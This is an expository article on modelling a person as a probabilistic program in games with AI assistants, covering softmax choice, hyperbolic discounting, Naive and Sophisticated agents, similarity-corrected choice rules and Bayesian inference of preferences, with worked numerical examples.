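# Modelling a human decision-maker as a probabilistic program in games between people and AI systems

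## Why a game between a person and a machine needs a model of the person

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Many interactions between people and AI systems have this form. For example, a driving system merges in front of a human driver, a software agent haggles with a customer, or an assistant prepares something before its user has decided what to do. To analyse such a game, an analyst needs a model of how the person will act, called the human model. This model can be written as a probabilistic program, which is code with random steps that encodes the person's aims, beliefs, biases and limited thinking. Cognitive scientists built tools for writing such programs to study the mind, and an analyst can use the same tools to work out what the person will probably do and how the machine should respond.

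### A small game

A person has a meeting across town, and a software assistant must book something for her before it knows how she will travel. She can take the train or drive, and the assistant can buy a train ticket or reserve a parking space. In the table, her number comes first and the assistant's second.

| | Assistant buys a ticket | Assistant reserves parking |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes the train | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
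| Person drives | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The person and the assistant are the players, and each player's options are called strategies. The numbers are payoffs, which represent how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. Here the two players' payoffs are equal because the assistant's designers built it to serve the person, and the train has a higher payoff because it is quicker.

A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given how likely the other player is to take each action. Let *p* be the probability that the person takes the train. The assistant's expected payoff is 2*p* from a ticket and 1 − *p* from a parking space, so the ticket is the best response whenever *p* is above 1/3. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. This game, which game theorists call HiLo, has three equilibria: train and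 ticket, car and parking space, and one in which both players randomise. In the third, the person takes the train with probability 1/3 and the assistant buys a ticket with probability 1/3. Their choices then fail to match with probability 4/9, and the average payoff is 2/3, which is lower than in either of the other equilibria.

Neither a list of the equilibria nor the rationality of both players settles what the assistant should book. Suppose she expects a parking space and therefore drives, while the assistant assigns probability 1 to her taking the train and buys a ticket. Each has made the best response to a belief, but both get nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) works through the same case with abstract labels and concludes that equilibrium play depends on correct beliefs about what the others will do. Common knowledge that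 everyone is rational is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The entry quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom other agents' acts are facts about an uncertain world, like the weather, and their payoffs matter to a player only as evidence for predicting those acts. Given the payoffs in the table, the assistant's choice depends only on *p*, so it needs a way to estimate *p*.

### Perfect rationality is also a human model

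Assuming that the person is perfectly rational is itself a way of modelling her, because it supplies a value for *p*, so it doesn't keep psychology out of the analysis. If she is perfectly rational and expects a ticket, she takes the train for certain and *p* is 1. Suppose, though, that four in five people in her position drive out of habit. The ticket then gives the assistant an average payoff of 0.4 and the parking space gives 0.8, so an assistant that assumes she is rational and chooses the ticket gets half the payoff it could have had.

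The assumption is common for a good reason. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, judge theories of human decision by two standards that matter to an engineer, whether they generalise to new situations and whether they predict accurately. Expected utility theory, on which a rational agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted payoff, generalises very well. Once the analyst knows what outcomes are worth to the person, they can predict the person's choice in any situation, using the same mathematics that engineers use to design machines. But the theory fails on accuracy. From the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented systematic violations of its axioms, and later research produced a long list of shortcuts and biases. The list improved predictions in the settings psychologists had studied, but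 gave little help in a new setting, where nobody could tell which shortcut would dominate.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that some supposed violations of expected utility theory are compatible with it, because the theory can accommodate people who care about risk, fairness or regret. A traveller who drives because she dreads a crowded carriage has different payoffs from those in the table, and her reasoning may be sound. Mistakes about evidence, such as the book's example of neglecting base rates, are harder to accommodate. If a traveller abandons the train after every warning of delays, without considering how seldom the warnings come true, adjusting her payoffs doesn't properly describe her error. Even where an adjustment does work, it helps the assistant only if somebody makes it before she travels.

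Games add a further difficulty because a player has to reason about the other player as well as the payoffs. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths, 2024) analysed over 90,000 human decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games of the kind shown above. It found that people's ability to respond optimally and to reason about others depends on how complex the game is. If that is right, a model that assigns people a single fixed degree of rationality is inadequate, even for games that fit in a small table.

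The simplest way to estimate *p* without modelling the person is to count how often people in this position took the train. This is hard to improve on when the situation recurs unchanged, but the counts no longer apply if the value of the train rises from 2 to 3. A trained neural network can generalize from one payoff table to another, but it needs a great deal of data. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, in which models by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from. On a later set of more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained network beat every existing psychological theory, but a model that mixed the classic theories matched the network and reached high accuracy with far less data.

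The remaining alternative is to write the person's decision process as a program and estimate its parameters from data. A programmer can include a neural network in the program, for instance to learn how much people value different sums of money, without changing the rest of the theory.

### The person as a program

An ordinary program gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input. A probabilistic program also makes random draws, so each run yields a sample from a probability distribution. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum describe this as taking a deterministic process and injecting noise at some point. Their basic random draw is `flip`, a weighted coin, so `flip(0.7)` comes out true 70% of the time.

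Here is a crude human model for the traveller, with invented numbers:

```
habit = flip(0.4)          # is she a habitual driver?

drives():
    if habit: return flip(0.9)
    else:     return flip(0.2)

monday  = drives()
tuesday = drives()

condition(monday is true)
return habit
```

The program draws `habit` once, because a trait lasts from one day to the next, and makes a new draw for each journey. Without the `condition` line, the program describes what the assistant should believe about a stranger, which is that she drives on any given day with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

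Conditioning restricts the possible runs to those that agree with an observation, in this case that she drove on Monday. The simplest way to do this is to run the program many times and discard the runs that disagree. In 1,000 runs, she is a habitual driver in about 400, and she drives on Monday in 360 of these. In the other 600 she is not a habitual driver, and she drives in 120. Discarding the runs in which she took the train leaves 480, of which 360 have `habit` true. The probability that she is a habitual driver has risen from 0.4 to 360/480, or 0.75. This updated probability is called the posterior, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the same answer.

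One journey is enough to change the booking. Before Monday, the probability of the train was 0.52, above the threshold of 1/3, so the assistant's best response was to buy a ticket. If the last line of the program returns `tuesday` instead of `habit`, the probability of driving is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. The probability of the train is then 0.275, which is below the threshold, so the best response is to book the parking space.

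A sum this small does not need a programming language, but one becomes useful as the model grows. One reason is that the modeller is not confined to a fixed family of formulas and can include loops, memory, plans and beliefs about other people's beliefs. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum state a theorem that the small mathematical language underlying their examples can represent any computable probability distribution. They also propose as a thesis, by analogy with the Church–Turing thesis about ordinary computation, that it can express any computable probabilistic model. This expressiveness is not evidence that any particular program resembles a person, since the same language can also express programs that do not.

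Parts of the program can also be changed separately. A modeller can replace the two lines about habit with a procedure that compares payoffs and picks the better option more often than the worse (softmax choice), without changing the rest. The chapter *Conditioning* in the web book *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* gives an example of reuse in a model of tug-of-war. Each player has a fixed strength, drawn from a bell curve. In any match a player has one chance in three of being lazy, which halves the pull, and the team with the greater total pull wins. By changing only the question and the condition, a modeller can use these definitions to infer how strong Bob is, given that he was on the winning side twice, or whether Bob and Mary will beat Jim and Sue, given that Mary is at least as strong as Sue. According to the chapter, a very similar model accurately predicted people's judgements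 about the strength of ping-pong players, without many free parameters.

Finally, the modeller does not have to derive a new method of calculation for each model. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) present Church, a language in which one general operation, `query`, can condition any program. They prove that the answer is well defined as long as the program and the test each halt with probability one and the test has some chance of returning true.

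A well-defined inference can still be slow to compute. Guess-and-check discards every run that fails the condition. If three coins are fair, half of all runs show at least two heads, but if each coin lands heads one time in ten, only about one run in 36 does. A long record of someone's exact movements is far rarer than that. More refined algorithms search for runs that satisfy the condition, which helps a good deal, but *Venture (2014)*, a paper on a later language in the same family, still describes using such programs directly in real applications as often infeasible. This is a serious limit for a machine that has to answer a person within a second.

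### Forward and inverse use

The traveller program was used in two ways, which Ho and Griffiths distinguish as forward and inverse models. Forward use predicts a person's actions from assumptions about her beliefs, goals and desires. Inverse use infers the beliefs, goals and desires that produced her actions. The 0.48 came from forward use and the 0.75 from inverse use. The 0.725 came from using both, since the assistant first had to learn something about the traveller and then predict her next journey.

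The inverse answer can be no better than the forward model it uses. The program treated one car journey as strong evidence of habit because it included no other reason to drive. If it also included heavy luggage as a reason, the same journey would be weaker evidence of habit.

In a game, the person also guesses how the system works and adapts to what it does, so a designer has to consider how she will interpret the system as well as how it should interpret her. In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, reported by Ho and Griffiths, people steered across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, past coloured tiles, some of which lost them 2 points. Some participants were asked only to do the task, while others were also asked to show an anonymous observer which colours lost points. An algorithm that inferred the tiles' point values from the paths made better estimates from the second group. The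 same person with the same aims moves differently when she has an audience, so a model of her that omits the audience will produce wrong inferences about her.

### Two lines of research

Researchers explained thought by asking what a rational reasoner would do before probabilistic programming languages existed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces Bayesian models of the mind to the 1950s. Early experiments found that people revised their beliefs in line with Bayes' rule, but too slowly. Kahneman and Tversky's work on neglected base rates then discouraged the approach until the late 1980s, when Roger Shepard used Bayes' rule to explain how people and animals generalise from one object to another. In 1990 John Anderson turned this into a general method called rational analysis, in which researchers identify the problem the mind has to solve, derive the best solution, and see whether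 people behave accordingly.

Griffiths's work belongs to this tradition. He took his doctorate in 2005 under Joshua Tenenbaum, and they later compared people's everyday predictions, such as how much money a film would make or how long a cake would take to bake, with the actual distributions of those quantities. Since then he has moved towards resource-rational models, in which people make the best use of limited time, memory and computation, and towards large data sets of the kind Zhu and colleagues collected.

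Critics have long objected to the assumption that people are rational. One reply in the encyclopedia is that a rational model is useful even where people deviate from it, because it makes the deviations visible. That is a reasonable argument for using the model in research, but it helps less during a game, when the machine has to act on the model's prediction and does worse if the prediction is wrong.

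The research that produced these programs began with a programming language called Church, which Noah Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka, Daniel Roy, Keith Bonawitz and Tenenbaum introduced in 2008. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2015) credits Church with introducing the idea of writing probabilistic models in a fully general functional programming language. Andreas Stuhlmüller, whom Goodman and Tenenbaum advised as a doctoral student at MIT, applied the approach to social reasoning. In 2014, he and Goodman published a paper on nested conditioning, which represents one agent's reasoning about another's. In his 2015 thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, Stuhlmüller argues that earlier formalisms let a modeller apply conditioning to a model but not represent it within one, and he gives examples from game theory, artificial intelligence and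 linguistics.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Owain Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman model a person's decision-making, including biases, as a probabilistic program and invert it to infer the person's preferences. Evans and Stuhlmüller also wrote an online book with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford presented as a guide to richer models of human planning. Its examples run in WebPPL, a JavaScript-based successor to Church.

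Goodman and Tenenbaum collaborated with both Stuhlmüller and Griffiths, but the two lines of research were not a joint programme. Stuhlmüller and his co-authors mostly studied how to express a reasoner and compute with it, while Griffiths mostly studied what a mind with limited resources ought to do. An analyst who wants a value for *p* can use both lines of work.

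## How a person's choice is written as a program

The traveller's program predicted her journeys from habit alone. It contained nothing about what she wanted, so it would have made the same prediction even if the train had become twice as fast. A more useful model derives the probabilities of her choices from her aims and beliefs, and a modeller can write one in a few lines.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2016) is an online book that teaches the technique step by step. It relies on a 2019 build of WebPPL because nobody actively maintains the language any more. StampyAI volunteers keep many of the book's chapters in a public collection of texts on AI alignment.

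### A single choice

The book begins with a diner called Tom, who wants pizza and can go to an Italian or a French restaurant. The program picks a restaurant at random, simulates the meal, and discards every run in which Tom doesn't get pizza. In all the remaining runs he goes to the Italian restaurant, so that is his choice. Researchers call this planning as inference, because the program starts from the desired outcome and infers the action that would produce it.

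The method goes wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose a meal can be bad (utility −10), good (6) or spectacular (8). The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. If the program keeps only the runs that end in a spectacular meal, Tom goes to the Italian restaurant 80% of the time, even though his expected utility is 3.2 there and 5.3 at the French restaurant. This happens because the program ignores the risk of a bad meal.

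The remedy is a softer kind of conditioning. Where `condition` deletes the runs that fail a test, `factor(x)` keeps every run and multiplies its weight by exp(*x*). The chooser then needs three lines:

```
choose():
    action = uniform_draw(actions)
    factor(alpha * expected_utility(action))
    return action
```

The program draws an action at random, weights it by how good it is on average, and returns it. Over all the runs, the probability of action *a* is

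P(*a*) = exp(α × EU(*a*)) / Σ exp(α × EU(*b*)),

where EU stands for expected utility and the sum runs over every available action *b*. This is softmax choice, and α, the noise parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. With α at 1, Tom now chooses the French restaurant 89% of the time.

Suppose the traveller expects the assistant to match whatever she does. The train is then worth 2 to her and the car 1.

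| α | Weight of the train | Weight of the car | Probability of the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 3 | 403.4 | 20.1 | 95% |

Adding 10 to both utilities changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling both utilities has the same effect as doubling α, so α has no meaning until the modeller fixes the scale of the payoffs.

Even if a designer gets the traveller's payoffs and beliefs right, the assistant can make the wrong booking if the designer misjudges α, which sets how noisy the traveller's choices are. Suppose she is sure that the assistant has reserved a parking space, so the train is worth 0 to her and the car is worth 1. At α = 1 she takes the train 27% of the time, which is below the threshold of 1/3, so the assistant should reserve parking. At α = 0.5 she takes it 38% of the time, so the assistant should book the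 train ticket instead.

The softmax formula is older than probabilistic programming. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace it to an axiom by the mathematical psychologist Luce that people choose each option with probability proportional to its desirability. Taking desirability to be the exponential of utility gives softmax. Roboticists call it Boltzmann rationality, and economists build it into games under the name quantal response equilibrium. It is popular in good part because it needs only one extra parameter and its probabilities vary smoothly with the utilities, which makes it easier to estimate utilities from choices.

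The softmax rule also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which is plausible. In another of the book's examples, a hiker can reach a peak by a short path above a steep hill, where a fall would be as bad for her as reaching the peak is good. On dry ground she takes the short path, and a moderate amount of softmax noise seldom sends her over the edge because that step is so bad for her. But if the ground is wet and one step in ten goes sideways whatever she intends, she takes the longer path. The slipperiness is part of the world, and she plans around it, whereas α describes the hiker herself.

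### Several choices in a row

Many actions matter mainly for what they make possible later. To value such an action, the person has to predict what she will do next, and she can only do that with some model of herself. Evans and colleagues express this as a pair of equations for their 2016 paper on ignorant and inconsistent agents:

C(*a*; *s*) ∝ exp(α × EU<sub>*s*</sub>[*a*])

EU<sub>*s*</sub>[*a*] = U(*s*, *a*) + E[EU<sub>*s′*</sub>[*a′*]]

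Here *s* is the current state of the world and C(*a*; *s*) is the probability that the person chooses action *a* in that state. U is the immediate utility, and E is an average over the next state *s′* and the next action *a′*. The next action comes from C again, so each equation depends on the other.

A program can do the same with two functions that call each other. The listing in the paper is in WebPPL, and in the notation used for the traveller it comes to this:

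```
agent(state, delay):
    action = uniform_draw(actions)
    factor(alpha * exp_utility(state, action, delay))
    return action

exp_utility(state, action, delay):
    if is_final(state): return 0
    now = utility(state, action) / (1 + k * delay)
    later = average over simulated futures of:
        next_state  = transition(state, action)
        next_action = agent(next_state, delay + 1)
        exp_utility(next_state, next_action, delay + 1)
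    return now + later
```

The variables `k` and `delay` model impatience. When `k` is 0, they have no effect, and the listing describes a patient planner. The function `agent` is the chooser from the one-shot case. To weight an action, it calls `exp_utility`, which adds the action's immediate utility to the average value of what follows. `exp_utility` computes that average by simulating the next state and calling `agent` to predict the next choice. That call requires further expected utilities, so the recursion continues until the simulation reaches a final state, where no more utility can be gained.

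Suppose α is 1 and the traveller can take a taxi from her door, worth 1.8, or walk to a square and choose there between the train, worth 2, and a hire car, worth 1. A perfect chooser values the square at 2 and walks. In the program, she takes the train only 73% of the time once she is in the square, so the square is worth 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73 to her. This makes her slightly more likely to take the taxi than to walk, at 52%. Modelling her this way assumes that people allow for their own future mistakes, which could well be false of many of them.

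The computation needed to plan this way grows quickly with the number of steps. With three actions at each step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten actions, but many of these sequences pass through the same states. Someone who can step left, step right or stay put has three ways to be back where she started after two steps, and the program needs to work out only once what she would do from there. Storing such answers for reuse is called memoization, and according to the book it reduces the running time from exponential in the number of steps to polynomial in the number of states and steps.

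### Beliefs that can be wrong

So far the person has known the state of the world. To drop that assumption, Evans and colleagues give the agent a probability distribution *p*(*s*) over possible states and let her update it by Bayes' rule when she makes an observation *o*:

*p*(*s* | *o*) ∝ *p*(*s*) × *p*(*o* | *s*)

She then weights each action by its utility averaged over the states she thinks possible. The program now contains two simulations, one of the actual world and one of the world as she believes it to be, and she can make mistakes whenever they differ.

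Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 90% chance that her line is running. Her phone shows a warning of delays, which appears 80% of the time when the line is closed and 20% of the time when it is running. Bayes' rule lowers her confidence that it is running from 0.9 to 0.69. A running train is worth 2 to her and a closed line 0, so going to the station has an expected utility of 1.38, against 1 for driving. With α at 3, she goes to the station 76% of the time. If the line is closed, that trip has a utility of 0, even though she reasoned correctly. An assistant that assumed she knew about the closure would have trouble explaining her choice.

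A modeller can also make the person's reasoning faulty. Deleting the prior *p*(*s*) from the update represents someone who neglects base rates and judges by the warning alone. Her confidence that the line is running then falls to 0.2, the expected utility of going to the station falls to 0.4, and she sets out for it only 14% of the time.

The agent's simulated future self also updates on what it expects to see, which gives information a value. If the traveller could check a live map before leaving, she would take the train when it was running and drive when it wasn't, for an expected utility of 1.69 if she chose perfectly. That is 0.31 more than without the map, so the program will predict, without a separate rule about curiosity, that she looks at the map if looking lowers her utility by less than 0.31.

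### Impatience

People often plan to do one thing and then do another when the time comes. Many of them would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but a significant proportion switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. The variables `k` and `delay` in the listing represent this pattern through hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the utility of an outcome *d* days away by 1/(1 + *kd*). With *k* = 1 and utility proportional to money:

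| | Value of $100 | Value of $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |

The person takes the $100 today, but she prefers the $110 when both sums are a month away. Once that month has passed, she faces the choice in the top row and changes her mind. A *k* of 1 is extreme, since it halves the value of anything that arrives tomorrow, but any *k* above 0.1 produces the same reversal.

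Impatience alone doesn't cause the reversal. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion. At 5% a day, the two distant sums are worth about $21 and $22 at first, and $100 and about $105 on the thirtieth day. Their ratio is the same both times, so the person still prefers the larger sum. The book cites a 1955 result by Strotz that any smooth discount function other than an exponential leads to reversals.

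Economists often use a simpler form called β–δ or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which an immediate reward counts in full and a reward *d* days away is multiplied by βδ<sup>*d*</sup>. Akagi and Kurashima use this form in *Delta Matters* to model people whose actions diverge from their plans. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, $110 tomorrow is again worth $55, while the distant sums are worth $50 and $55. This form also produces reversals, so they are not evidence for the hyperbola in particular. A modeller who prefers this version needs to change only the line of the program that computes `now`.

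### Alice and Beth

An impatient person's choices depend on both her discount function and whether she foresees her own changes of mind. Evans and colleagues distinguish a Naive agent, who assumes that her future self will weigh things as she does now, from a Sophisticated agent, who correctly predicts her future choices, including the ones she would now regret.

The Naive and Sophisticated agents differ in one argument of the program. The listing gives the Naive agent, which predicts its next action with `agent(next_state, delay + 1)`. Its simulated future self therefore discounts rewards by their delay from today, as the present self does. Changing the call to `agent(next_state, 0)` gives the Sophisticated agent, whose simulated future self discounts rewards by their delay from the moment it chooses. In both versions, the present self still discounts the consequences by their delay from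 today. When either agent really acts, `delay` is 0, so only the Sophisticated agent's predictions match what it goes on to do.

The paper illustrates this with two women looking for lunch on a grid of streets. The grid has a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, and the shortest route to the café passes D2. Alice, who is Naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route, reaches D2 and goes in. Beth, who has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids D2 and eats at the café.

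The following invented numbers reproduce both walks. A doughnut is worth 10, lunch at the café is worth 30, *k* is 1, and both women choose without noise.

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut at D1 | 3 | 2.5 | |
| Doughnut at D2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Café by the short route | 7 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Café by the long route | 9 | 3 | |

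At the start, Alice ranks taking the short route to the café highest and expects to follow it. At the door of D2, the doughnut is worth 10 to her and the café, three steps further on, is worth 7.5, so she stops for the doughnut. Beth foresees that the short route would end with a doughnut at D2, which is worth only 2 to her at the start. The long route is worth 3, so she takes it. If roadworks closed the long route, she would go straight to D1 for 2.5. If the café were worth more than 40, she would expect to be able to walk past D2, so she would take the short route. The paper describes the same two fallbacks for Beth.

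Alice's walk is inefficient whatever she wanted for lunch. If she wanted a doughnut, D1 was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. A patient planner without noise would never take that path, so it is informative about her. Beth's detour is harder to interpret, since she might enjoy the walk. In the paper's experiments, people shown such routes also attributed them to temptation.

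A Sophisticated agent who prefers the $110 will pay a small amount now to prevent herself from taking the $100 later, much as some people arrange for a friend to drag them out of bed. A Naive agent sees no reason to pay and ends up with the $100. The book describes a conflict of interest between the person's present and later selves, because her present self does better if she is Sophisticated and her later selves do better if she is Naive. An assistant that locks the doughnut shop on Beth's behalf therefore favours her present self over her later selves.

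### Planners who look only a few steps ahead

Alice plans all the way to the last step, which real people often can't do. Even with memoization, planning under uncertainty becomes unmanageable as the number of possible observations grows. The book therefore adds two agents that shorten the calculation.

The Reward-myopic agent plans as if everything ended after a fixed number of steps, takes one step, and then plans again. She does well when good short-term choices add up to a good long-term result. In one demonstration, she chooses 100 times between two slot machines with unknown odds, considering only the next payout, and wins about as much on average as someone who knew the odds. She succeeds partly because her choices are noisy. Without noise, she would never try the machine that looked worse and discover that it was better. The same planner would not climb a mountain for the view if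 the top was more steps away than she plans ahead, because she would consider only the tiring climb.

The Update-myopic agent takes all future rewards into account but assumes that she will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. Suppose she is in a foreign city and knows of a restaurant of quality 3. A few blocks away are two others, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, and she doesn't know which is which. Somebody who planned properly would walk over, see which was busy, and eat at the better one. The Update-myopic agent assumes that she won't be able to tell them apart when she gets there, so she values each at the average of 2.5 and goes to the restaurant she knows. In the code, her simulated future self skips the belief update once `delay` passes the cutoff. Like Alice, she mispredicts her future self, but her mistake is about what she will know rather than what she will want.

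There is some evidence that people resemble this second planner. The book cites research in which myopic updating fitted human behaviour well on slot-machine problems with win-or-lose payouts. Those problems suit the shortcut unusually well because a player can try any machine at any time, so the good fit is weak evidence about how people search a city.

### Errors that are not random

Each of these additions explains some behaviour that softmax would otherwise treat as random. The main objection to relying on α alone is that it leaves all such behaviour to chance. The book gives the example of Fred, who smokes every day, knows the health risks and has tried several times to quit. A softmax model without temptation can explain his smoking if he likes it on balance or chooses almost at random. The first explanation doesn't account for his attempts to quit, and the second implies that he would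 be just as erratic about where he lives and what he eats if the stakes were similar. Random error describes throwing a ball or locating a distant sound better than it describes a habit that anyone who knows Fred could predict.

Procrastination shows how much the choice of error model can matter to a forecast. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort and brings a reward of 4 the next day, minus 0.1 for each day of delay. For a Naive agent with *k* = 2, doing the task today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, and doing it tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45. She waits, and the next day she makes nearly the same comparison and waits again. After eight days the reward has shrunk to 3.2 and the deadline has arrived. Working is now worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, which is more than the 0 she would get by not working, so she does the task.

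The book applies two models to a person with this record. Under the model that allows only softmax noise, it becomes almost certain as the days pass that she doesn't care about the task. With two days left, this model puts the probability that she will do it at the last minute at 0.005, while a model that also allows for Naive discounting puts it at about 0.2. Both probabilities are low, but a machine deciding whether to do the work for her would act very differently on one than on the other. When she finally does the task, the softmax model can explain it only if she valued the task highly and chose with extreme noise.

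A fixed α also can't represent a person who improves with practice. Someone using a new ticket machine makes many mistakes in the first week and few in the tenth. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, object that methods for inferring preferences usually assume a person who is already close to optimal. They propose two descriptions of a learner. In the first, she is "no-regret", meaning that her average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the second, her behaviour converges to softmax choice. They prove guarantees for some ways of learning her preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The objections to softmax still apply to the behaviour that the second learner converges to.

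### Near-duplicate options

Softmax has another defect, which would remain even if people's errors were random. It treats every entry in the list of actions as a separate option, so its predictions depend on how the programmer wrote the list. With α at 1, the traveller takes the train 73% of the time when the alternatives are "train" and "car". If the programmer replaces "car" with six equally good car parks, their six weights of 2.72 total 16.3 and the probability of the train drops to 31%. That is below 1/3, so the assistant cancels the ticket and reserves parking, although nothing about the traveller has changed.

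Bobu and colleagues tested whether people choose as softmax predicts by asking online participants to pick a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw two equally short routes, one on each side of the obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right that were very similar to the one already there. If each route on the right is as attractive as the single one was to the first group, softmax predicts that 23% of the second group will choose the left. The actual share was 41%, or about 15 of 37 people.

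The difference was statistically significant, and the design didn't have to assume that people were indifferent between left and right, because the first group's choices showed whether they were. However, the sample was small, and people only picked from routes drawn on a screen. The result is reasonable evidence that softmax overcounts similar options, but it can't show precisely how people count them.

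Psychologists and economists had long known of the problem, and early fixes grouped identical or similar options. A later proposal by Gul and colleagues, the attribute rule, has the person choose an attribute first and then an option that has it. The traveller would choose between rail and road, and then between car parks. In a probabilistic program, only the line that draws the action has to change. The program now draws "train" or "car" with equal probability, and then a car park if it drew "car", instead of drawing uniformly from all seven entries. The weights from `factor` stay the same, and the probability of the train returns to 73%.

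Groups work less well when similarity is a matter of degree, as it is for the path of a walker or a robot arm, where there is a continuous range of routes between any two. For these cases Bobu and colleagues propose a rule called LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides the softmax weight of each option by a measure of how many others resemble it:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(*R*(*a*)) / Σ *s*(*a*, *b*),

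where *R* is the reward and *s*(*a*, *b*) is the similarity between options *a* and *b*. An option with no near neighbours keeps its full weight, and three near-identical routes get a third each. In the grid experiment LESS predicted that 47.5% would go left, exactly as before, and the observed 41% did not differ significantly from that. The observed figure does lie between the two predictions, so perhaps the extra routes attracted a few people after all. They might do so for good reason in the case of the car parks, since a driver with six to choose from is more likely to find one that suits her.

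The repair requires the modeller to decide what makes two options similar and how quickly similarity fades with distance. Bobu and colleagues set the rate of fading automatically, from the density of the available routes, but they still have to assume which features the person uses to compare routes. For example, most drivers see two car parks on the same street as near-duplicates, but they are quite different to a driver who can't manage stairs if only one of them has stairs.

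## Inferring a person's aims and biases from what they do

The previous section used the human model to predict actions from payoffs. An assistant usually also has to infer payoffs from actions, because nobody tells it what the traveller's payoffs are. It observes only that she drove to work on a day when the train was running, and it has to work out why. Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning, and economists call it structural estimation. In slides for a talk on their 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues argue for inferring preferences instead of copying past actions, because a preference is an enduring cause, while the actions it produces change with the circumstances.

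### Scoring explanations

The designer lists the possible settings of the human model and gives each one a prior probability. They then run the model under each setting to find its likelihood, which is the probability of the person's actions under that setting. They multiply each setting's prior by its likelihood to get a score, then divide that score by the sum of all the scores to get the setting's posterior probability.

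The traveller in the earlier example uses a train line that runs on 90% of days. Her phone shows a warning on 80% of the days when the line is closed and 20% of the days when it is running. One morning there is a warning and she drives. The next morning there is no warning and she takes the train. The designer considers two possible explanations and gives each a prior of 0.5. The first is that she prefers the train, valuing a running train at 2, but neglects base rates and judges by the phone alone. The second is that she reasons correctly but prefers the car, valuing a running train at only 0.5. In both cases she values the car at 1 and a closed line at 0, and α is 3.

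| | Likes the train, neglects base rates | Prefers the car, reasons correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning:** her confidence that the line is running | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Expected utility of going to the station | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Probability that she drives | 0.858 | 0.877 |
| **No warning:** her confidence that the line is running | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Expected utility of going to the station | 1.60 | 0.49 |
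| Probability that she takes the train | 0.858 | 0.176 |
| **Likelihood of both mornings** | 0.736 | 0.155 |

The first morning provides almost no evidence, because both explanations predict that she will drive. It lowers the probability that she neglects base rates from 0.5 to 0.49. The second morning raises it to 0.736/(0.736 + 0.155), or 0.83. The prior still matters after two observations. If the designer had thought base-rate neglect rare and started the probability at 0.2, it would have reached only 0.54.

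For the next booking on a day with a warning, the assistant doesn't need to know which explanation is right, since she will probably drive either way. The explanation matters if the assistant can talk to her. The line is running on 69% of the days with a warning, and telling her this would be no use if she prefers the car but would help if she likes the train, because going to the station is then worth 1.38 to her on average, compared with 1 for driving.

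### Aims, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues apply the same procedure to many more settings. They describe a person by a list of properties, θ = (*p*(*s*), U, Y, *k*, α). These are her beliefs about the state of the world, her utilities, her discounting type, the strength of her discounting, and her noise parameter. The type Y is either no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated. For a sequence of actions *a*<sub>0:*T*</sub>, the posterior is

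P(θ | *a*<sub>0:*T*</sub>) ∝ P(*a*<sub>0:*T*</sub> | θ) × P(θ).

The prior P(θ) treats the properties as independent and gives equal probability to all values within fixed limits. The likelihood comes from running the softmax planner with particular values of those properties. To compute the posterior, the program replaces each continuous quantity with a grid of values and scores every combination. This gives exact answers on the grid but suits only small problems, since ten values for each of six quantities make a million combinations.

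Inference usually gives a set of linked possibilities. For Alice, who set off for the vegetarian café and ended up in a doughnut shop, the inference is that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, her walk puts limits on her utilities. With the numbers used earlier, where a doughnut is worth 10 and *k* is 1, the café must be worth more than 20 to her, or she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop. It must also be worth less than 40, or she would have walked past the second doughnut shop.

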